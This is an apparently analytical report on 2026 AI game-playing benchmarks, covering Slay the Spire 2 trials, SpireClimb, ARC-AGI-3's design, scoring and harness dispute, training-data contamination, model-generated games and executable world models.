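The agent won 3 of 10 runs without stored summaries or skills, and 6 of 10 with skills. If skills made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 37% of experiments of this size (p ≈ 0.37), so the result is only suggestive. The summaries of earlier runs made no visible difference, since the agent won 6 of 10 both with and without them.

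Even 3 wins in 10 is better than the other results Cheng and colleagues cite. Five model configurations won no runs at the same difficulty in AGI-Eval, an earlier public benchmark. The developer reported a human win rate of 16%, which presumably includes many beginners. Part of the agent's advantage comes from its harness. The main model made a median of 67 strategic decisions per run, while ordinary code or a faster model with a short prompt handled roughly 500 others, including choosing targets in fights. According to Chen and Xie, the agent also played mainly as the Silent, a character from the original game, so its wins are weak evidence of how models cope with the new characters.

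*DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and improved only the harness, the software around the model. A second AI system, a coding agent, studied records of play and rewrote the harness. The team compared different kinds of help for the coding agent, with the model playing the Ironclad at the easiest setting. This table gives the results on held-out runs, whose seeds (the numbers that fix a game's random events) the coding agent had not worked with.

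| Help for the coding agent | Mean floor reached | Runs that cleared the first act |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 18.17 | 17% |
| Records of the model's own runs | 23.17 | 50% |
| Own runs and guides from the web | 24.83 | 50% |
| Own runs and recordings of human play | 28.83 | 100% |

Judging by the percentages in the last column, each row covers only six runs, so one lucky run moves a figure by 17 points. The gain from human recordings is still large enough to take seriously, especially as the development runs showed the same ordering. Che and colleagues think recordings help more than guides because they show the situation in which a player made each choice, whereas a guide may recommend a strategy without explaining when to use it. This matches the March trial, where the models applied the advice about lean decks at the wrong time.

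Even the best harness reached only floor 29 of about 50 on average. By then, the harness also contained lessons from people who knew the game, so the result measures how well an agent can use examples of an unfamiliar game, not how well it plays without them.

The team ran the same comparison on Balatro, a card game from 2024. Neither practice nor web guides helped much on held-out runs. Progress in rounds was 16.83 with the starting harness, 16.33 after practice, 17.00 with web guides and 20.00 with human recordings. Perhaps the model's training data already included most of the written advice about Balatro, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

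### SpireClimb and the hardest difficulty

Ou and Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, introduced SpireClimb, a test from the research group Epoch AI, on 14 October 2026. They reported that the best models win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Both figures are for the original game, not the sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, give the results for each:

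| Win rate | Original, easiest | Original, hardest | Sequel, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 20% | – |
| Top human players (estimate) | – | 85% | 95% |

Epoch added the sequel to check whether prior knowledge was inflating scores on the original. Astra, an OpenAI model, won a larger share of runs on the sequel, but estimates of human performance show that the sequel's hardest setting is also easier. One way to adjust for this is to compare the odds of winning (the ratio of wins to losses). The top players' odds are about 28 times Astra's on the original and about 35 times on the sequel, so Astra is roughly as far behind experts on both games. Mantell and Stewart seem right to conclude that the scores on the original did not come solely from prior knowledge.

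The comparison doesn't show how well Astra handles content it has never seen. The newsletter gives one win rate for the whole sequel, not separate rates for returning and new characters. According to Chen and Xie, SpireClimb also lets models read the game's wiki while they play, so a model can look up Osty or the sandworm instead of working them out.

Chen and Xie got a much worse result from the same model on the same version of the sequel. They gave Astra a text description of the game and no wiki, and set it to its maximum reasoning level at Ascension 10. It lost all 11 games. If its true win rate were 35%, it would lose 11 in a row less than 1% of the time. The two set-ups differ in several ways that could matter:

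- Astra played from text in Chen and Xie's test and from screenshots in SpireClimb.
- Chen and Xie's harness kept little history. Each prompt contained the current situation, a note of up to 1,200 characters that Astra maintained, and its notes on its last four actions.
- Astra could use the wiki in SpireClimb but not in Chen and Xie's test.

To get closer to Epoch's conditions, Chen and Xie also had Astra play the Defect from screenshots, with access to the wiki and the open internet. It lost all 8 games. A model with a 35% win rate would lose 8 in a row about 3% of the time, but the Defect might be harder for Astra than the average character. Chen and Xie did not record the seeds, and the screenshots were lost, so they treat these games as an unverified observation. They also point out that Epoch's published data don't link to records of individual runs, so outsiders can't check the 35%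 figure either.

Astra's true win rate at the hardest setting therefore remains uncertain. The evidence is clearer that it can play most of a run competently. In the 11 games without a wiki, it reached the final bosses five times and floor 34.5 on average. One of Chen and Xie's specialized programs averaged floor 32.8 on the same seeds and won one game. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost all 12 games it finished in the same harness and reached floor 12.4 on average, before the first boss.

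Chen and colleagues found that human players of all skill levels won 11–20% of the Ascension 10 runs they uploaded to a public database, depending on the character, though on slightly later versions of the game. The 16% reported for Ascension 0, a much easier setting, falls within that range, probably because most people who play at Ascension 10, the hardest setting, have worked their way up to it. If Epoch's disputed 35% is right, Astra wins more often than these players but far less often than experts.

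### How long a new game stays unseen

The experiment with old and new characters works only if the model finished training before people began writing about the new ones. The two Claude models in the March trial meet this condition because Anthropic released them before the game came out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol months after the game, and stated training cutoffs are too unreliable to show whether their training ended before March. Chen and Xie tested a build of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 1017, which suggests 17 October.

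Mantell and Stewart's weaker claim, that models know less about the sequel than about the original, is very likely true. A quiz like the one Ashok and colleagues gave models about Pokémon would measure the difference. For example, asking Astra how Osty works, without showing it the game, would take a few minutes.

Material about the sequel built up quickly. Chen and colleagues cite the developer's figure of 3 million copies sold in the first week, which meant a very large number of people who might write about it. Guides soon covered the basics, including Untapped.gg's *Slay the Spire 2 Ascensions Guide*, which lists the handicap that each difficulty level adds. In mid-April, GosuGamers' *Slay the Spire II update targets Ascension, economy and top builds* covered the first major update, which can make earlier guides wrong. Researchers have published a good deal of material themselves:

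| Date in 2026 | What was public | Where |
|---|---|---|
| March | An explanation of Osty, doom and the sandworm's timer | *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* |
| May | A database of 576 cards, 293 relics and 115 monsters | Spire Codex, cited by Cheng and colleagues |
| July | Records of 298 games played by AI agents, with prompts | Cheng and colleagues |
| November | Every decision in 23 games, with the models' stated reasons | Chen and Xie |

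The March post explains the mechanics that the models misread. If a later model handles Osty well, it may have worked out the rule from the on-screen description, or it may have read about the earlier failure. Publishing a detailed account of a test on a new game makes the game less useful for testing later models.

This complicates measuring progress with a single new game. Astra got much further at the hardest difficulty than the Claude models did with the Necrobinder in March, and it is surely a stronger player. But the Claude models could not have learned about the sequel in training, while Astra may have trained on several months of guides. A rise in score from one generation of models to the next therefore reflects both better play and more exposure to the game. One solution is to rerun older models alongside new ones on each new release, so that none has seen the game.

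A game stops being unseen much sooner when a model has web access, because the model can read guides written after its training cutoff. A model from February 2026, for example, can read a wiki page written in May. Tests that allow web access, such as SpireClimb, measure how well a model uses reference material during play. This is a useful skill that human players also rely on, but it differs from working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Che and colleagues found that adding web guides raised the mean floor from 23.17 to 24.83, which suggests that the effect of web access can be modest, at least when it reaches the player only through a rewritten harness.

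An update can make a game useful as a test again by adding content that a model hasn't trained on. Mega Crit added a sixth character, the Fool, in a version that was available by November 2026. Astra was already in use by then, so it can't have trained on guides to the finished character. Having it play the Fool and the Ironclad without a wiki would repeat the March experiment with a much stronger model. The researchers would need enough runs with each character, and would need to account for the possibility that the Fool is harder to play.

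Testers can also write their own games instead of waiting for a studio to release one. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes a text adventure with ten rooms, in which the player has to find three keys and use them correctly on a final door. The hardest puzzle involves a room that rotates when the player turns a crank elsewhere. James ran new models on the game as they came out, and Claude Opus 5 solved it. By then, James had been publishing articles about these tests since April 2026, so even a home-made game may not stay unseen for long.

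## How are games built so that no model can have seen them?

A new home-made game can still resemble older games, and its content can leak once testing starts. The most elaborate attempt to deal with both problems is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation, which has run yearly competitions on abstract puzzles since 2024, set up its own game studio for ARC-AGI-3. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the studio built 135 games.

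### What the player sees

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the agent receives the current grid, or a short series of grids if something moved, and a list of the actions it may take. Each game uses some of seven possible actions, which are five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The game does not change between turns, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage.

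In the official prompt, ARC Prize tells the agent only that it is playing a game and should win, and how to reply. The agent has to work out what each key does, which object it controls, if any, and what counts as winning. The games' public names are four-character codes, such as ls20, because a descriptive name could give away the rules.

Unlike the programs in GVGAI's planning track, an ARC-AGI-3 agent gets no list of objects and no simulator. It has to work out for itself which coloured cells form objects, and it can learn what a move does only by making it.

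The games may presuppose only what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of basic expectations about the world:

- Objects persist, and they can collide or hide one another.
- Shapes can have symmetries, holes, and an inside and an outside.
- Things fall, keep moving and bounce.
- Some objects pursue goals.

Designers are not allowed to use letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, or cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". This makes most of what a language model has read useless, but the model can still use conventions that many games share. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one of the public games, tu93, as a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. A model that has read about thousands of mazes can guess without instructions that it should avoid the guards.

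The limits also narrow what the games can test. ARC Prize acknowledges in the same article that the games have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, so they contain nothing like the random card offers in Slay the Spire 2.

### Checking that a game is new and winnable

ARC Prize requires each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the collection. To check the second requirement, it compares the programs needed to solve the games. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. For example, if each game takes 200 lines of code to solve, a combined program of 200 lines or fewer would suggest that they are too similar. This test compares the new games only with each other, so it can't detect that one of them is essentially an existing game such as Sokoban. For that, ARC Prize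 depends on its designers' knowledge of games.

Software then checks that levels are hard to win by luck. One program presses buttons at random for up to a million steps, and it must not beat any level after the first. Another maps the positions a player can reach and estimates how often random play would win, which must be at most 1 in 10,000. First levels are tutorials, so the limits are looser. Random play beats the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

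As a last check, ARC Prize had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games without instructions at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them, playing independently, finished every level.

ARC Prize correctly describes the result as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person finishes every game. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. In the game bp35, only two of 14 players finished. The success rate on the hidden games is probably lower, because ARC Prize deliberately made the public ones easier.

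### The scoring formula

The ARC-AGI-3 score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number people needed the first time they played the game. Only moves that reach the game count, so thinking or running code doesn't affect the score. Restarting a level counts as an action and never takes the agent back to an earlier level, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

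To set the human baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it from fewest actions to most and takes the upper median, which is third place out of four or five. It originally used second place but found that one lucky run could set the baseline. People who gave up are left out, so the baseline doesn't represent everyone who tried the level.

The technical report defines the score in three steps. The score for a level is

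S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. An unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game is the smaller of two numbers:

(w₁S₁ + … + wₙSₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)  and  (w₁ + … + wₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of levels, k is the number the agent finished, and the weight w of each level is its position in the game, so level 1 has weight 1. The first number is a weighted average of the level scores, and the second is a cap that depends on how far the agent got. The final score is the plain average over all games.

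Suppose a game has six levels, weighted 1 to 6, so the weights add up to 21. On level 3, the human baseline is 24 actions and the agent takes 30, so its level score is (24/30)², or 0.64. Level 3 is worth 3/21 of the game, so this adds 0.64 × 3/21, or about 9.1 percentage points, compared with 14.3 for matching the baseline. If the agent also matches the baseline on levels 1, 2 and 4 but never finishes level 5, it scores (1 + 2 + 1.92 + 4) / 21, or about 42.5%, for the game. The cap for four finished levels is 10/21, or 47.6%, so it makes no difference here. It would lower the score of an agent that had been much faster than people on all four.

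The squaring penalizes trial and error. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

As written, the formula gives a very fast agent a level score of 1.15², or about 1.32, but the maximum is 1.15 elsewhere in the report and in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. This discrepancy affects only how much a fast level can make up for a slow one, since no game can score above 100%.

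ARC Prize also limits the number of actions, which could matter more. To save money, it stops an agent on its official leaderboard once the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The report calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow would earn at most 4% of the level's credit. That is true for the level itself, but an agent has to finish each level to reach the next. An agent that is slow to understand the game could therefore be stopped on level 2 and earn nothing on the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

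### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize divided the games into three sets. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper about playing the games, describes the running conditions for the private set in ARC Prize's competition on the website Kaggle.

| Set | Games | Who can see the games | How agents play them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | However they like |
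| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize and the companies whose models it tests | ARC Prize sends each screen to the company's servers |
| Private | 55 | ARC Prize and a few partners | Offline, on one graphics processor, within nine hours |

In ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. ARC Prize reversed the balance because it suspects that companies trained on its earlier puzzles, deliberately or not. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta in its reasoning. This matches the colour code of the ARC puzzles, which the prompt did not include.

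Hiding the test puzzles doesn't help much if they closely resemble the public ones. A company can ask a model to write similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train on the correct ones and repeat this millions of times. ARC Prize therefore gave the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games mostly different mechanics from the public games. It also excludes public-set scores from its official leaderboard, and it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves to show how little those scores mean.

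Games in the semi-private set could leak. Companies don't hand over their best models, so ARC Prize has to send them the hidden games, one screen at a time. It requires the companies to agree not to keep any of the data, but admits that some risk remains. A record of one successful run would reveal most of a game's rules, and outsiders can't check that every company keeps its promise. A leak would matter more now that the best score on this set has risen from under 1% in March to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

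Running the private games offline removes that risk, but it also excludes the strongest models. ARC Prize stated this in the rules of its 2025 competition, which barred internet access and therefore any system that runs on a company's servers, such as GPT or Claude. Offline games can test only models small enough to run on the competition's hardware.

Most outside researchers can't use either hidden set. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests its agent on the 183 levels of the 25 public games, because ARC Prize doesn't release the others for general academic use. People have discussed the public games widely online, so any model with a recent training cutoff may have learned about them in training.

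However the games are divided into public and hidden sets, a company can still train on imitations, which are easy to make. For an unrelated purpose, *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) created 20 families of games with the same grid, colours and kinds of action as ARC-AGI-3, each in ten visual styles. A large company could produce thousands. Such practice is less useful because ARC Prize gave the hidden games different mechanics, but a model would still get used to exploring coloured grids without instructions.

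ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it by testing only general-purpose models without specially prepared software, but it can't inspect the models' training data. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, published under the EU's AI Act, describes the data obtained privately from third parties only as covering "a diverse set of domains", so outsiders can't tell whether that data includes puzzle games.

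### Newly built games of familiar kinds

The games in OmniGameArena, which Lin and colleagues published in June 2026, look much more like commercial games. The team built all twelve in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used engine for 3D games. Seven are for one player, three are two-player contests and two require cooperation. They include obstacle courses, a shooting game and several timed games about delivering orders.

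Before releasing the games, the team searched the web for each game's name, task wording, rules and scoring events, and excluded anything already online. The team created the layouts, scripted events and winning conditions itself, but some of the scenery comes from a marketplace for ready-made assets, so a model may have seen individual objects before.

For comparison, the researchers also ran their screenshot test on BALROG, lmgame-Bench and Orak, three earlier benchmarks that reuse existing games. A model such as Gemini had to name each game and describe how it works.

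| Benchmark | Games | Named correctly | Mechanics described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| *lmgame-Bench* | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

The first column of percentages supports the claim that the games are new. Lin and colleagues treat the second as a measure of how much a model has memorized, but no model can have memorized the rules of games that did not yet exist. The model must have worked out the rules of half the new games from the pictures and its knowledge of similar games. It could have done the same with some of the older games, so the 100% figures probably don't reflect memory alone. In BALROG, the model described the mechanics of all six games, including the two it couldn't name.

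Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same kind of knowledge in the notes it wrote after playing one of the cooperative games. Players in this game carry parts to a workbench and then to a counter, but Claude described it as "kitchen-style", presumably because cooperative cooking games work that way. Designers who want a game to look and feel like a commercial one can hardly avoid such overlap with a genre.

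### An open engine with hidden cards

TCG-Bench hides only part of a game. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) presents it as a two-player card game in the style of Magic: The Gathering. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. Champions stay on the table and attack, spells have a single effect, and tricks take effect when a condition is met, such as an attack by the opponent.

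TCG-Bench has a public game engine, which handles turns, card types and winning, and a private set of 30 cards. The best strategy depends on the cards, so studying the engine doesn't reveal it. If the cards leak, the researchers can write new ones without changing the engine. They also released a separate public set of cards so others can repeat experiments and try out methods. Unlike an ARC-AGI-3 player, a TCG-Bench player receives the rules and the card text, so the benchmark tests how well a model plays rather than whether it can discover the rules.

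The opponent is a program that judges each legal move by playing out random games, like Monte Carlo tree search but without the tree. Playing out more games makes it stronger.

Alrashed and colleagues store the private cards on machines with no network connection, but they also tested models such as Gemini and Grok through the companies' servers. Those models can't play without the card descriptions, which have to be sent to the servers, so the private cards are only semi-private for them.

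Replacing leaked cards would also make old and new scores hard to compare, although the paper argues otherwise. In its own tests, Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, won about 33% of its games with the private cards and about 19% with the open ones against an opponent that tried two random games per move. If a new set of cards can change the win rate that much, researchers would have to rerun every model after a leak.

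Alrashed and colleagues also tested the effect of contamination by further training SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. They conclude that even a little exposure to a game inflates scores, without any access to the exact test games. This is a good argument against testing models on chess, but it applies to TCG-Bench too, because anyone can generate practice games with its open engine and cards. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, since the standard setup replaces a badly formatted answer with a random move.

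### Games written by models

Writing games by hand is slow, and any hidden game could leak. If a model could write the games, researchers could replace a benchmark in a few days. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to write 1,000 two-player games for $1,162. Each game had a rulebook, a program and a description of the moves. The researchers then trained an opponent for each game by having a program play against itself.

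Only 126 games passed the checks. The team removed games that crashed, ran past 100 moves or needed too much computing power. To make sure the opponent could be beaten, they saved four versions of the self-taught player for each game, compared them in pairs, and kept the game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time. The losing version became the opponent for language models.

This last check may be weaker than it sounds. Verma and colleagues write that they compared the versions "across six matches". If that means six matches per pair, a game of pure luck would pass about three times out of four, because at least one of the six pairs would usually end 5–1 or 6–0 by chance.

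The researchers also played ten of the surviving games themselves and found that all matched their rulebooks. That is encouraging, but if a fifth of the 126 games were faulty, a random sample of ten would still contain no faulty games about one time in ten.

The checks also changed the mix of games. Games about choosing and combining numbers rose from 20.3% of the original 1,000 to 36.7% of the final set, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. Verma and colleagues think that number games are easier to program correctly. A benchmark built this way is therefore skewed toward games that a model can program without mistakes.

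Checking that the games are new is even harder. The team used a plagiarism detector to compare the programs with each other. The typical program had a similarity of 0.41 to its closest match, compared with 0.72 for known cases of plagiarism. Like ARC Prize's test, this measures how varied the collection is, not how much it differs from existing games. Two programs for the same old game can also look quite different.

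At least one of the games Verma and colleagues describe isn't new. In "Isolation", players take turns claiming squares on a line, never next to a claimed square, and the last player to move wins. Mathematicians have studied this game since the 1970s as node Kayles. When the team repeated the process with GPT-4o, a weaker model, only ten of 1,000 games passed the checks, and eight of those were close copies of tic-tac-toe. The team leaves a proper study of originality to future work.

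Human feedback makes the games more playable. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) started from popular games in Apple's App Store and the computer game store Steam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuilt 100 of them as small browser games. A person then played each one and asked for corrections, nearly five times on average. The process took about half an hour per game. The team published 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

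The copies have new code but play much like the original games. Volunteers rated their mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. Ying and colleagues intended this because they want to sample the games people play. As a result, a model may have read plenty of advice about the original. The same process lets people invent variants with new mechanics, which would test generalization better.

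Other projects check generated games with software. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) has a model extend a text adventure that people wrote, then runs the result with agents that act at random and sends any errors back for repair. Random agents are good at finding crashes but not impossible quests, so the researchers also have people play the games. In *Environment Duels* (2026), models design text games for other models, and the prompt asks the designer to explain why every version of its game is solvable. This check depends on the designer's reasoning being correct.

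*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* uses a stricter method. Each of its 20 families of games has a solver that finds the shortest way to finish a level from a given position, which proves that the level is winnable. The solver doesn't make the ideas behind the level new, and the paper notes that models already know about path finding, parity and matching.

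## Why did ARC-AGI-3 scores rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months?

Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) gives 0.51% as the best verified score on the semi-private games, which only ARC Prize and the companies it tests can see. The next models scored no higher, with 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

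The table combines two sources. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one score for each model release up to 20 November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standings ARC Prize published on 4 December, which give separate scores for two harnesses. All scores are for the semi-private games and use RHAE, which compares an agent's actions with those of first-time human players.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
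|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The *Results* page doesn't label the harness used for each score. Its scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match their provider-adapter scores, so its 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is almost certainly an adapter score too. The jump on that page from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September reflects both a new model and a new harness. The best score on the standard harness also rose, from 0.51% to 81.2%.

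Only the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are near 100%. ARC Prize lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%, the October build of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 2.55%.

### What a model remembers between moves

A language model has access to earlier requests only through what the harness resends. Each turn in ARC-AGI-3 is a new request, so the harness determines how much of the earlier game is available to the model.

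The standard harness carries the model's visible notes through the game, and the model chooses what to write in them. The provider adapter instead uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning, the text the model produces before it answers, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, the adapter also replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

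ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The setting made little difference with the adapter, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but on the standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) on games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

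With reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Astra presumably had little or no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the benefit must come from keeping a better record of the game. On the standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%), possibly because a model that can't think privately does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

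### The dispute over the standard harness

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8% on simple two-dimensional puzzle games. ARC Prize had studied 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the models often noticed what a single action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. After reviewing its own model's games, OpenAI blamed much of the model's confusion on the harness.

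The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit allows at most 42 screens. A model could forget how a game worked before finishing the first few levels.

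OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games through its own API, with private reasoning retained and compaction switched on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official harness. OpenAI argues that its settings are the fair ones because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

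News coverage made the improvement look larger than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score is from the public games, which ARC Prize deliberately made easier, while Opus 5's is from the semi-private ones.

The same article includes a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. Chollet objects to harnesses that are designed for this benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings that any customer can use. Companies offer different settings, which creates what he calls "a potential parity issue", but he thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

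ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It keeps the standard harness because giving every model the same minimal software allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. It also believes that a system with human-level general intelligence should be able to manage with notes it chooses for itself.

The two harnesses are useful for different purposes. The adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test, because the people who set the baseline could remember what they were thinking one move earlier. The standard harness is better for ranking models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it by almost 11 points, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

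### Executable world models

Some harnesses also let the model write and run code. The agent can then build an executable world model, a program that reproduces the game's rules as the agent understands them. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't supply a simulator for trying out moves, but the agent can use this program as one.

Suppose that an agent finds itself in a maze with a moving patrol. It might start with an invented program like this:

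```
def predict(state, key):
    player, patrol = state
    target = step(player, key)
    if target not in WALLS:
        player = target
    patrol = step(patrol, "left")
    return player, patrol

def first_mistake(history):
    for before, key, after in history:
        if predict(before, key) != after:
            return before, key
```

The function `predict` contains the agent's current theory of the game, which is that a key moves the player one cell unless a wall is in the way, and that the patrol always moves left. The function `first_mistake` replays every move the agent has made so far and returns the first one for which the theory gave the wrong result.

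The agent then works in a loop:

1. It makes a few moves in the real game and records each screen.
2. It runs `first_mistake`. Perhaps the patrol turned round when it reached a wall, while the program predicted that it would walk into the wall.
3. It corrects the rule and replays the history again, until the program reproduces every recorded screen.
4. It searches for a winning plan inside the program. With four keys there are about a million possible sequences of ten moves, which a computer can check quickly, and none of them counts as an action in the real game.
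5. It carries out the plan, compares each new screen with the prediction, and returns to step 3 if they differ.

Many agents add a step to simplify the program, for instance by replacing three special cases with one rule that covers them all. A simpler rule that fits the same observations is more likely to hold on the next level.

A program can reproduce past observations and still be wrong. The patrol in this example might chase the player when the two come close, and the agent wouldn't know until it happened.

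Astra took a similar approach to tu93, the ARC-AGI-3 maze game with guards and patrols. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model execute code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for the rules of combat and another for the patrols' movements. A fourth program checked its predictions against the real screens. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

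A world model can be written as notes instead of a program. When Astra could carry only notes forward, it invented a shorthand for them. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in the right order.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Harnesses that run code reached almost 100% on the 25 public games while official scores were still low. Schema, a harness that Zeng and colleagues announced in July, has the model decide which parts of the screen are objects, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against past observations and use it to plan. It scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

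Schema got a second attempt at some games. Zeng and colleagues ran each game once, used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. A rerun could raise a game's score but not lower it, whereas the human baseline comes from people's first attempts.

NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its AVO system, running on Claude Opus 5, had finished all 183 public levels and scored 100%. NVIDIA first built AVO to speed up the low-level programs that run on its graphics processors, then connected the same agent to the games through new tools, which makes AVO a better example of a general system than a harness built for the benchmark. The agent has a persistent memory, and a supervisor program can intervene when it stops making progress. NVIDIA compares the 100% with a baseline of 30% for Opus 5 alone, but the 30% matches the model's official score on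 the harder semi-private games, so the harness probably added fewer than 70 points.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are easier to compare because they all come from the same model and the same public games:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, July | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
| Coding agent with a checked world model | about 99% |

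The last row comes from *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, a July study by Sergey Rodionov. Rodionov's earlier agent combined several techniques, so nobody could tell which ones were responsible for its results. The new study is an ablation, which adds the parts one at a time. All four versions use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and can write and run Python:

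- The textual version keeps a written description of the game.
- The executable version must also maintain a program that simulates the game.
- The simplification version adds prompts to simplify that program.
- The verification version adds a fixed structure for the program and tools that check whether it exactly reproduces past screens.

Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Each version played every public game once, with no memory of other games. All versions did better with the stronger model and with more reasoning, and these gains were often larger than the differences between versions. With GPT-5.5, the textual version beat the executable one at both effort levels. Adding simplification helped in three of the four settings. The verification version always did best, though sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources.

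Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the verification version finished every level in fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. The textual version also finished every level, with 41% fewer actions than the baseline. A strong enough model therefore didn't need a formal world model to finish the public games efficiently. It could keep notes, write small programs when useful, and work in one continuing conversation.

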